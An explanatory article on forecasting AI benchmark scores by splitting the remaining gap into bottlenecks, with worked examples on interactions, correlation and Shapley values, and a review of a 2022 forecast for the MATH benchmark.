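# Forecasting AI benchmark scores by splitting the remaining gap into bottlenecks

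## What it means to split a benchmark forecast into bottlenecks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system passes. Researchers use these scores to compare systems, and forecasters try to predict them months or years ahead. One way to do this is to list the obstacles, or bottlenecks, that hold current systems back. The forecaster estimates how likely developers are to remove each one by a given date and how many points the score would gain as a result, then adds up the results.

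*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. A language model marks each answer against a short list of criteria, and the answer counts only if it meets all of them. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% of the questions right, and human annotators got 93.1%. A forecaster therefore has 46.4 missing percentage points to explain, or 39.5 if models can't be expected to beat the human score.

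People loosely call a benchmark saturated when few points are left to gain. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the top scores cluster well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human level, since they can pass it and still score differently from one another.

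To measure the bunching, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. They then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. With their default settings, the visual benchmark above gets about 0.47, a "moderate" value, although nearly half the points are still missing. The index uses the best score so far as a proxy for the ceiling, but a forecaster needs the real ceiling and has to examine the tasks to find it.

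### What a trend line leaves out

The usual alternative is to extrapolate. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On past data, the method's typical error for the best models was about 9.5 points. For January 2026, assuming well-tuned agents, they forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 66% on Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports results of 80.9% and 82%, respectively, at the end of 2025.

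One forecast was 6 points too high and the other 16 too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from models that predated the shift to long step-by-step reasoning. The forecast that was too high is more instructive, because part of its error probably came from the tasks.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report and the code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. The engineers judged 59.4% of them flawed, which is about 82 problems, or 16 points of the whole benchmark. For instance, one test imports a function by a name that the problem description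 never gives, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

Epoch AI doubts that flaws capped the score. It cites analyses that found error rates of 5 to 10%, and notes that 87% of the problems have been solved by a model at least once. Memorization may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. So the 16 points were hard to earn by skill, but not strictly out of reach. A list of bottlenecks can include this information, unlike a curve fitted to dates and scores.

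### The method in steps

1. Fix the benchmark, the date and the scoring rules, including the version and the tools that the system may use.
2. List the bottlenecks, and attach each one to the failed tasks that it accounts for.
3. Define "solved" for each bottleneck, in terms that someone could check on the date.
4. Give each bottleneck a solve probability and a gain in points. The gain is the stand-alone gain: the rise in the score if this obstacle disappeared and everything else stayed the same.
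5. Multiply each probability by its gain. The product is that bottleneck's contribution.
6. Add an entry for causes not on the list.
7. Sum the contributions and add the current score.
8. Compare the total with a trend forecast. A large difference is a reason to look for a missing entry in the list or a break in the trend.

As a formula:

expected score = current score + sum of (solve probability × gain)

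The rules in the first step can matter more than any bottleneck. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on the same model reached 62.2%. Benchmarks also change between versions. On 27 October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released a fifth version of its composite index, which added two tests, upgraded three, removed three and changed the weights. A forecast for "the index" is now ambiguous unless it names a version.

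The gain in the formula has to count how many more tasks pass, even when a repair removes nearly all the errors of one kind. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) improved an AI agent's harness, meaning the prompts, memory and tools around the model, without changing the model. On AppWorld, where agents write Python code to look up and change data in various applications, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B initially failed 384 tasks because it couldn't produce or run the application calls properly. With the final harness, only 18 of those tasks still failed that way. A forecaster who defined "solved" as the disappearance of call errors would count the bottleneck as 95% gone. But only 216 of the tasks succeeded, while the other 150 got past the calls and failed on their content, for example on which object to change. The gain was therefore 56% of the tasks, and even that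 overstates the effect of repairing call errors, since the final harness contained other repairs as well.

The entry for unlisted causes can be positive or negative. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires, so they discover further gaps once systems have passed the original ones. This is a reason to shrink the listed gains, but developers also make improvements that nobody listed, which is a reason for a positive entry. Wang and colleagues mark a failure as unresolved when they can't determine its cause from their records. A forecaster can do the same and assign those tasks a modest gain.

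Broken tasks also need an entry, but not all of them lower the ceiling. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. The best score still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, passing the limit of about 70% that would apply if no system could pass a broken task. Some of the broken tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes.

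### An example in which the sum is correct

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks worth one point each, and the best system passes 60. Of the 40 failures, 15 happen only because the system misreads charts, 10 only because the documents are too long for it, and 5 only because it can't operate a spreadsheet. The remaining 10 tasks have wrong answer keys, and the forecaster expects no further points from them.

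| Bottleneck | Gain in points | Solve probability | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread charts | 15 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Long documents | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Spreadsheet use | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Wrong answer keys | 0 | – | 0 |

The expected score is 60 + 9 + 5 + 4 = 78. Adding the gains works because each failed task falls under exactly one heading and needs only one repair. The sum would be wrong if some tasks fell under two headings (overlap) or needed two repairs at once (a positive interaction).

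### Expected scores and threshold forecasts

An expected score is an average over the possible outcomes and may not be one of them. In the example, the expected score is 78, but the final score can only be 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 or 90. A threshold forecast is the probability that the score reaches a given level by the date. If the three repairs are independent, the chance of at least 80 is 54%, and the chance of 90, which requires all three, is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%.

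Now suppose the repairs tend to arrive together because a single new generation of models would bring all of them. In the extreme case, whenever the least likely repair happens, the other two also happen. The chance of reaching 90 is then 50%, and the expected score is still 78. So the gains and solve probabilities are enough to calculate an expected score when the tasks are separate, but a threshold forecast also requires an estimate of how correlated the repairs are.

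Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They also estimated that the score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses a score built from ten broad abilities, on which GPT-5 had 57%. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a publicly released model will exceed 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Those two probabilities don't determine an expected score for either date, because they don't specify how far below 95% the best score would be if no model exceeded it.

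### Three ways to list the causes of one gap

Forecasters can group the causes of the remaining gap by type of error, missing ability or expected technical improvement. The results on the visual benchmark can be used for all three. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by error and attributed 53% to perception (misreading what is visible), 41% to latent inference (missing what the scene implies) and 5% to reasoning from correctly understood facts. They also divided the tasks by ability. GPT-6 Astra did best on temporal and causal questions, at 58.2%, and worst on social understanding, at 46.1%. Finally, they tested two technical improvements, more reasoning effort and tools for manipulating the images, and each brought only modest gains.

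These are alternative accounts of the same missing points. If a model gets the question about the parked cars wrong, the failure may count as misjudged size in the list of errors and as weak physical and spatial logic in the list of abilities, and a measuring tool might fix it. Under any of these descriptions, a correct answer adds one task to the score, or about 0.2 points. Guo and colleagues' breakdown has many such cases. Misjudged size and fit account for 62% of the failures on questions about what an object or space permits, and for 56% on questions about what is within reach. If a forecaster explained all 46.4 missing points by error type and again by ability, adding both lists to the current score would count those points twice and give a forecast of 146.4%.

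Each kind of list has a weakness. A list of errors comes from actual answers, so there is some evidence for its gains, but it doesn't show when anyone will fix perception. The percentages above also pool the failures of 25 models and may not fit the best one. A list of abilities often matches the benchmark's sections, so it is easy to see how many points each ability could add. The forecaster still has to judge how hard each ability is to achieve. Khoja and Hiscott do this by sorting the missing abilities by the advance each requires: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the pretrained transformer, the design behind current language models. Dates are easier to estimate for a list of technical improvements, since people are already working on most of them, but the gains are guesses until someone runs the experiment.

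It seems best to use one list for the sum and the others as checks. On the visual benchmark, a forecaster who expected 20 points from better perception would have to reconcile that with the modest gains from extra reasoning and image tools. The improvement may have to come from training better models, and if so, the solve probability should reflect how soon that is likely.

Some forecasts split a problem in a similar way but don't add points. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* adds the time until AI systems saturate a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks to the time from there until an AI outperforms the best human programmers. A forecast of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 multiplies the probabilities of a series of events that must all happen. The effect of an unsolved bottleneck depends on the arithmetic. In a sum of points, the forecast loses only the points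 that solving the bottleneck would have added, and in a sum of delays, the final date moves later. In a product, one impossible step brings the total to zero, and even five steps with an 80% chance each give a total of only 33%.

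## When the contributions can be added: a worked benchmark of 100 tasks

In the earlier example, every failed task needed exactly one repair, so adding the gains gave the right answer. Some tasks need more than one. To answer a question about a chart on page 90 of a report, a system has to both read charts and handle long documents, so it gets no point if only one of these is repaired. Other failed tasks can be fixed by either of two repairs, and once a system has one, the other adds nothing. An exact formula for the expected gain covers these cases and gives the size of the error from adding contributions.

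### The exact formula

By the forecast date, developers will have solved some set S of the listed bottlenecks, possibly none or all of them. Let P(S) be the probability that they solve exactly that set, and G(S) the number of points the score then gains. The expected gain is the average over all the sets:

expected gain = sum over every set S of P(S) × G(S)

With two bottlenecks, A and B, there are four sets: neither, only A, only B, and both. Let pA and pB be the solve probabilities, gA and gB the stand-alone gains, and I the interaction, so that solving both bottlenecks gains gA + gB + I. The probability pA includes the cases in which developers also solve B, so the chance that they solve only A is pA − P(both). The same goes for B. Therefore:

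expected gain = (pA − P(both)) × gA + (pB − P(both)) × gB + P(both) × (gA + gB + I)

Most of the P(both) terms cancel, which leaves:

expected gain = pA × gA + pB × gB + P(both) × I

The first two terms are the contributions that the additive estimate sums, so its error is P(both) × I. The estimate is too low when the interaction is positive and too high when it is negative.

### Thirty tasks that need both repairs

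Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks worth one point each, and the best system passes 30. Misread charts (A) are the only obstacle on 20 tasks, and long documents (B) are the only obstacle on 10. Another 30 tasks can be passed only if both problems are solved. The last 10 fail for other reasons, which the forecaster expects to persist. The probability of solving A is 0.6, and the probability of solving B is 0.5.

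| What developers solve | Score | Probability if A and B are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 30 | 0.2 |
| Only A | 50 | 0.3 |
| Only B | 40 | 0.2 |
| Both | 90 | 0.3 |

The stand-alone gains are 20 and 10 points, so the additive estimate of the expected gain is 0.6 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 17 points. But the two repairs together gain 60 points, which is 30 more than the sum of their stand-alone gains. If the repairs are independent, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the interaction adds 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. The expected gain is then 26 points, and the expected score is 56.

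If the repairs aren't independent, P(both) can be as high as 0.5, the probability of the less likely repair. It can't be lower than 0.1, because the two solve probabilities add up to 1.1. The expected gain is therefore between 20 and 32 points, so 17 is too low whatever the correlation. Without knowing the correlation, even a forecaster who knew both solve probabilities exactly could only narrow the expected gain to this 12-point range.

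Counting every task on which a bottleneck appears produces the opposite error. Misread charts appear on 50 tasks and long documents on 40, so this gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 points, almost twice the true figure. The method counts the 30 tasks with both bottlenecks as solved when only one repair has arrived, and counts them twice when both have.

This mistake is easy to make because an error analysis usually counts how often each category appears. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft guide for engineers, Ng (2022) recommends looking through about 100 errors and ticking every category that applies to each. In an example about a program that recognizes cats, 8% of the errors involve dogs, 43% involve lions and other great cats, and 61% involve blurry pictures. These add up to 112%, so if no picture shows both a dog and a great cat, at least 12% of the errors must be blurry pictures of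 one or the other.

Ng describes each share as a "ceiling" on what a project could gain. If a program is 90% accurate and 5% of its errors involve dogs, then perfect handling of dogs would raise its accuracy to 90.5% at most. A ceiling is enough for Ng's purpose of choosing what to work on next, but a forecast requires the gain itself. In the 100-task benchmark, the ceiling for chart reading is 50 points and the stand-alone gain is 20.

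Some evidence suggests that tasks often depend on several abilities. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the skills needed for 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. It named an average of 2.9 skills per question, which fell to 1.5 groups per question after they merged similar skills into 100 groups. Not all of these skills are bottlenecks, since a system may lack only one of those a question needs. A forecaster can also use merging to remove some interactions from a forecast. If two bottlenecks nearly always appear on the same tasks and those tasks need both repairs, they can become one entry, with a single gain and the probability that developers solve both.

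### When either repair is enough

On another benchmark, the best system passes 60 tasks and fails 30 because of arithmetic errors. Either better mental calculation or a calculator tool would let it pass all 30. It would still fail the other 10 tasks. The solve probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.5.

Each repair has a stand-alone gain of 30 points, so the additive estimate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 33, which is more than the 30 points available. The interaction is 30 − 60 = −30. If the repairs are independent, both arrive with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the expected gain is 33 − 0.3 × 30 = 24. As a check, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 30 is also 24.

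Economists call things that can replace each other substitutes, and things that are worth more together complements. Correlation between repairs lowers the expected gain if they are substitutes and raises it if they are complements. When P(both) rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected gain from the two arithmetic repairs, which are substitutes, falls from 30 to 18 points, because the second repair adds nothing when it arrives with the first. In the benchmark with charts and long documents, where the repairs are complements, the same change raises the expected gain from 20 to 32 points. A forecaster who expects one new generation of models to bring every repair at once should therefore raise the estimate for complements and lower it for substitutes.

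You can't tell from error counts which case applies. Suppose an error analysis finds 20 tasks with only bottleneck A, 10 with only B and 30 with both. Under independence, the expected gain is 26 tasks if those 30 need both repairs and 41 if either repair is enough. Finding out which is true requires reading the failed attempts or, better, running a repair experiment.

Researchers who study educational tests have models for both cases, and *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to AI. It starts from a table of the abilities each question requires. Under a conjunctive rule, an AI model needs all of those abilities to answer correctly, apart from lucky guesses and slips, while under a disjunctive rule it needs only one. The conjunctive rule suits mathematics problems with many steps.

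*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a physics test, uses a more general model that allows for both patterns. The chance of a correct answer is a baseline plus an effect for each ability the person has, an interaction for each pair of those abilities, and terms for larger groups. The formula for the expected gain has the same structure. Adding contributions means setting all the interaction terms to zero.

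### Correlation without interaction

As in the earlier example, correlation doesn't affect the expected score when the interaction is zero, because P(both) drops out of the formula. It does affect the spread of possible scores:

variance = gA² × pA × (1 − pA) + gB² × pB × (1 − pB) + 2 × gA × gB × (P(both) − pA × pB)

If the 30 shared tasks in the earlier benchmark with charts and long documents are also out of reach, the two repairs add 20 and 10 points and do not interact.

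| | P(both) = 0.1 | P(both) = 0.3 (independent) | P(both) = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Standard deviation | 6.4 | 11.0 | 14.2 |
| Chance of at least 40 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of at least 50 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of at least 60 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

If the repairs tend to arrive together, very good and very bad outcomes both become more likely. A forecaster who wrongly assumes they are independent will then be too pessimistic about reaching 60 and too optimistic about reaching 40. The chance of reaching 50 doesn't change, because it depends only on the chart repair. Repairs can also be negatively correlated, for example if a company has the staff to work on only one.

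With an interaction, the expected score can be even less representative. In the original benchmark, where 30 tasks need both repairs, the expected score under independence is 56. The chance of reaching 56 is only 30%, because the score is 90 if both repairs arrive and 50 or lower otherwise.

### Tasks made of several steps

So far, each repair has either rescued a task or not. But many tasks for AI agents have several steps, and a system sometimes fails at each. Suppose every task has two steps and the system gets each one right half the time, independently, so it passes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the tasks. Raising one step to 90% brings the score to 45%, and raising both brings it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Each step raised alone gains 20 points, so adding both gains to the original 25% gives only 65%. The remaining 16 points are the interaction, which exists even though neither step affects the other.

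Each repair multiplies the score by 1.8, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interactions between two medical treatments on both the ratio and additive scales. The additive interaction is the response rate with both treatments, minus the rate with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. With the four scores above, that is 81 − 45 − 45 + 25 = 16. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. A forecaster who adds up points needs the additive interaction, which isn't necessarily zero when two steps work independently.

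Small failure rates compound over many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to data from the research organization METR, which measures a task's length by the time people need for it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

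Ord has since changed position, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rates fall as a task continues. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this either, because the same pattern would appear if the failure rate were constant within each task but some tasks were harder than others.

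Differences in difficulty can also make a forecast wrong if it multiplies average success rates. If each task has two steps and a system gets each step right on half the tasks, multiplying gives a score of 25%. The actual score is 50% if it succeeds on the same half both times, and zero if it succeeds on opposite halves. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs of an agent on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Successes therefore seem to cluster on certain tasks, and if successes on the steps within a task cluster in the same way, multiplying the averages gives too low a score.

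Other effects lower the true score. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps and found that accuracy fell even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones.

Agents can also recover from errors, which a simple product ignores. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, their agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10% chance of avoiding a fatal error for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, that chance rises to about 60%. On a benchmark of long tasks, poor error recovery may be worth listing as a separate bottleneck.

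### Weakest links and score ceilings

Under a weakest-link rule, the total equals the lowest component score. Suppose a system scores 40 on charts and 60 on documents, and developers could raise either to 90. Fixing charts alone raises the total from 40 to 60, and fixing documents alone adds nothing. Fixing both adds 50 points, which is 30 more than the sum of the separate gains, so the interaction is 30. If developers have a 0.6 probability of fixing charts and a 0.5 probability of fixing documents, the additive estimate of the expected gain is 12 points. The true expected gain is 21 points if the two fixes are independent.

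*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes a range of averages between the ordinary mean and the weakest-link rule that give progressively more weight to low scores. Fourati applied them to GPT-5's results on ten broad abilities, which included a zero for storing long-term memories. The ordinary mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. The geometric mean was above zero only because the zero was replaced with a tiny positive number. Under the stricter rules, progress on the other nine abilities would hardly raise the average until memory improved.

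Most benchmarks count the tasks passed, so a weakest-link rule applies within each task but not to the total. It can matter for the total when a target sets a minimum for every component, or when the overall threshold is so high that no component can be weak.

A score ceiling creates a negative interaction. Suppose the current score is 80 and wrong answer keys prevent any system from exceeding 90. Two improvements would each gain 8 points alone. Together they would raise the score to 96 without the ceiling but only to 90 with it, so the interaction is −6. With solve probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the additive estimate of the score is 80 + 4.8 + 4 = 88.8, but the expected score under independence is 87. Capping the total at 90 wouldn't correct the error, because 88.8 is already below 90. The forecaster has to apply the ceiling to each combination of improvements before averaging.

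Ceilings matter more as scores rise. In Ng's example, wrong labels lower the program's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. That loss accounts for 6% of its errors at 90% accuracy and 30% at 98%.

### More than two bottlenecks

Each bottleneck is either solved or unsolved on the forecast date, so a list of n bottlenecks has 2^n possible outcomes. Ten bottlenecks give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. That is too many gains to estimate by judgment, but if a table records which repairs would make each failed task pass, a short program can count the tasks that any combination would fix.

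If the repairs are independent, the probability of each combination is easier to calculate because it is a product of individual probabilities. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same calculation in game theory, where Guillermo Owen introduced it. Players take the place of repairs, and each joins a group with its own probability. For the benchmark with charts and long documents, Owen's function is 20x + 10y + 30xy, where x and y are the two solve probabilities. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, it gives the expected gain of 26 points.

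Estimating the interaction for every pair of repairs isn't always enough. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a market in which a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and odd gloves are worthless. On a benchmark, a long-document repair might be like the only left glove, and two alternative chart repairs like right gloves. Suppose 30 tasks need the document repair and either chart repair, and each of the three repairs has an independent 50% chance of arriving. Every stand-alone gain is zero. The document repair has an interaction of 30 with each chart repair, so adding the two pairs gives an expected gain of 15 points. The true expected gain is 30 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 11.25 points, because the pairs count the 30 tasks twice when all three repairs arrive. To correct for this, the forecaster needs a further term for the group of three.

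Shapley's paper also explains the Shapley value, a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. It credits each player with the average amount that player adds when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the benchmark with charts and long documents, making the chart repair first adds 20 points, and the document repair then adds 40. Making the document repair first adds 10, and the chart repair then adds 50. The averages are 35 points for charts and 25 for documents, which add up to the full 60.

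These averages add up to the right total, but using them as the gains in a forecast overestimates the expected gain. They give 0.6 × 35 + 0.5 × 25 = 33.5 points, while the true figure is 26 under independence and at most 32 under any correlation. The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to each repair, so the forecast weights the interaction by 0.55, the average of the two solve probabilities. The correct weight is the probability that both repairs happen, which is at most 0.5.

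Either of the two arithmetic repairs would rescue the same 30 tasks, so each gets 15 points of credit. This time the forecast is too low, at 16.5 points when the possible range is 18 to 30. For two repairs that interact, Shapley values give a correct forecast only if the repairs are equally likely and always occur together.

Dividing credit fairly is a different problem from forecasting. The Shapley value assumes that all the repairs end up in place and treats every order as equally likely. To calculate a repair's Shapley value with Owen's function, one gives all the other repairs the same probability of being made, finds how much the repair would add on average, and then averages over all probabilities from 0 to 1. This calculation doesn't use the forecaster's own solve probabilities.

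*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure that does use the probabilities of the combinations. It is the expected total when a player joins minus the expected total when it doesn't. In the benchmark with charts and long documents, the expected gain under independence is 40 points if developers solve the document problem and 12 if they don't, a difference of 28. If they solve it only when they also solve charts, the figures are 60 and 4, a difference of 56. The Shapley value of the document repair is 25 in both cases. Koster and colleagues prove that, in general, no probability distribution over the combinations makes their measure equal the Shapley value.

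### Checks before adding the contributions

Comparing the sum of the gains, before multiplying by the solve probabilities, with the number of points available can reveal interactions between repairs. The two arithmetic repairs have gains of 30 points each, but only 30 points are available, so the sum must count some tasks twice. A sum below the limit doesn't rule out interactions. In the benchmark with charts and long documents, the stand-alone gains add up to 30 points although 60 are available, which suggests that some tasks need more than one repair.

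The forecaster next finds the pairs of bottlenecks that need a joint estimate. If each repair can only help, and each task either passes or fails, then a task listed under two bottlenecks can change their interaction by at most one point. The error from a pair is therefore at most the number of shared tasks times the smaller of the two bottlenecks' solve probabilities. With three shared tasks and a smaller probability of 0.5, the error is at most 1.5 points, which most forecasters could ignore. With 30 shared tasks, it could be as large as 15 points. Ten bottlenecks form 45 pairs, but the forecaster needs to estimate P(both) and the joint gain only for pairs that share many tasks.

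A forecaster can test the estimate of the joint gain by reversing the order of the repairs. The document repair adds 10 points today and 40 after the chart repair, a difference of 30. The chart repair adds 20 points today and 50 after the document repair, also a difference of 30. Both differences equal the interaction, so if a forecaster's two differences don't match, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

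If one repair is sure to come before the other, it is simpler to estimate the gains in that order. Suppose developers will solve long documents only if they have already solved charts. The expected gain is then 0.6 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 32 points. This is exact because the 40 points for the document repair already include the interaction.

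## The 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark, scored item by item

In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, spent an hour with his research group forecasting the best scores that AI systems would reach on two benchmarks by 30 June 2023. He published a list of the improvements they expected, with the number of points most of them would add. A year later he recorded what had happened to each one, so readers can check the predicted causes as well as the total scores.

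The two benchmarks were MATH, a set of about 12,000 problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 school, university and professional subjects. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023) reports that computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, while the best model got about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021.

### How each improvement got its points

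The MATH forecast started from Minerva, a Google model that *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a few weeks earlier. Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages and papers, which raised its MATH score from 8.8% to 33.6%. The researchers then raised the score to 50.3% with majority voting, in which the model solves each problem 64 times and the most common final answer is used. Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right answers agree.

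Steinhardt's group looked for further improvements and used Minerva's own results to estimate several of the gains:

- Better selection than majority voting: 8 points, possibly up to 25. A smaller Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, solved each problem 256 times. For at least 68% of the problems, one of those attempts was correct and properly reasoned, but voting picked the right answer for only 43.4%. A perfect way of choosing among the attempts would therefore have gained about 25 points.
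- More mathematical fine-tuning data: about 5 points. The largest Minerva had trained on only 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of a 38.5-billion-token dataset. The 5 points were an intuitive guess.
- A better-trained base model: 4 points. DeepMind's research on a model called Chinchilla implied that PaLM had seen too little text for its size. Steinhardt reckoned that correcting this would be like making PaLM four times larger. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters, a factor of 8.7, had gained 7 points, so a factor of four would gain 4 or 5 if every doubling is worth the same.
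- Better chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps before answering: 3 to 5 points, possibly up to 10.
- A larger model: about 2 points.

At their ordinary values, these five gains add up to 22 to 24 points. At their highest values they add up to 46.

### From the list to a median of 73%

Steinhardt estimated the total gain directly instead of giving each improvement a solve probability and adding up the contributions. If Google or another large organization tried to improve on Minerva, he gave a 75% chance of a gain of at least 14 points, a 50% chance of at least 21 and a 20% chance of at least 28. His median of 21 is close to the sum of all the listed improvements at their ordinary values. That would make sense if nearly all of them succeeded, or if some failed and others gained much more than their ordinary value.

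Steinhardt then allowed a 12% chance of almost no progress. He counted six major language-model papers since the start of 2019, a rate of 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random, the chance of a year without one is 18%. For papers aimed specifically at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which makes the chance of none 33%. If the two kinds of paper appeared independently, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. If a year without language-model papers always lacked mathematics papers too, it would be 18%. Steinhardt thought the two were positively correlated, and his 12% is halfway between these figures.

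The list and this 12% together imply a median score of about 69%. With 12% of the probability on almost no gain, the overall median falls at about the 43rd percentile of the other gains, or 19 points. Extrapolating the trend gave a slightly higher score. The record had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 16 months, and another year at that pace would have brought it to about 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He combined these estimates by intuition into a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 74%. His final distribution put 10% of the probability below 55% and 10% above 90%.

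### Two lists of the same missing points

The group also estimated that calculation mistakes caused about 30% of Minerva's remaining failures, or 15 points, and considered them fairly easy to fix. The evidence for that share was indirect. Lewkowycz and colleagues had classified 201 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Minerva got wrong and the 62-billion-parameter version got right. Calculation errors accounted for 70 of the smaller model's failures and faulty reasoning for 82. A larger model had already solved all of these problems, so those that the largest Minerva still got wrong may have had a different mix of errors.

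The 15 points for calculation errors overlap heavily with the gain from better selection. An arithmetic slip that ruins most attempts at a problem will often be absent from a few, and a good selection method would find those few. Steinhardt estimated that the largest Minerva would produce a correct answer to about 80% of the problems if it had enough attempts, so perfect selection could gain up to 30 points over voting. Adding the full 15 points to that would explain 45 of the 49.7 missing points and leave fewer than 5 for faulty reasoning, misread questions and everything else, which isn't plausible.

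The listed methods also overlap with one another. The 8-billion-parameter model's calculation errors disappeared when Google used a larger model, and a calculator would presumably have removed many of them too. Steinhardt gave about a 50% chance that someone would try a calculator if a large laboratory published a paper on mathematics. He noted that a calculator had raised PaLM's score by 4 points on a set of easier word problems. He avoided the worst of the double counting by using the error list to check the total instead of adding it in.

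### The result: 69.6%

The best eligible score was 69.6%, from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on mathematical text and on correct solutions it had generated, then took a majority vote over 1,860 sampled solutions to each problem. The score was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, 3.4 points below his median.

In his review, Steinhardt guessed how the rise from Minerva's score divided among the causes:

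| Improvement | Points in the 2022 forecast | What happened | Points in the 2023 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better selection than voting | 8, up to 25 | Worked, but broke the question's rules | 0 |
| More fine-tuning data | about 5 | OpenAI used less than Google had | −1 |
| Better-trained base model | 4 | Probably came with GPT-4 | +4 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, up to 10 | Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | +8 |
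| Larger model | about 2 | Probably came with GPT-4 | +5 |
| More pre-training data | not listed | Probably came with GPT-4 | +2 |
| Total | 22 to 24 | | 18 |

The total was nearly right partly because errors cancelled. The two improvements with the largest ordinary values, selection and fine-tuning data, were forecast to add 13 points together but lowered the score by 1. The other three listed improvements were forecast to add 9 to 11 points and, according to the review, added 17. Comparing only the median with the result therefore makes the list look more accurate than it was.

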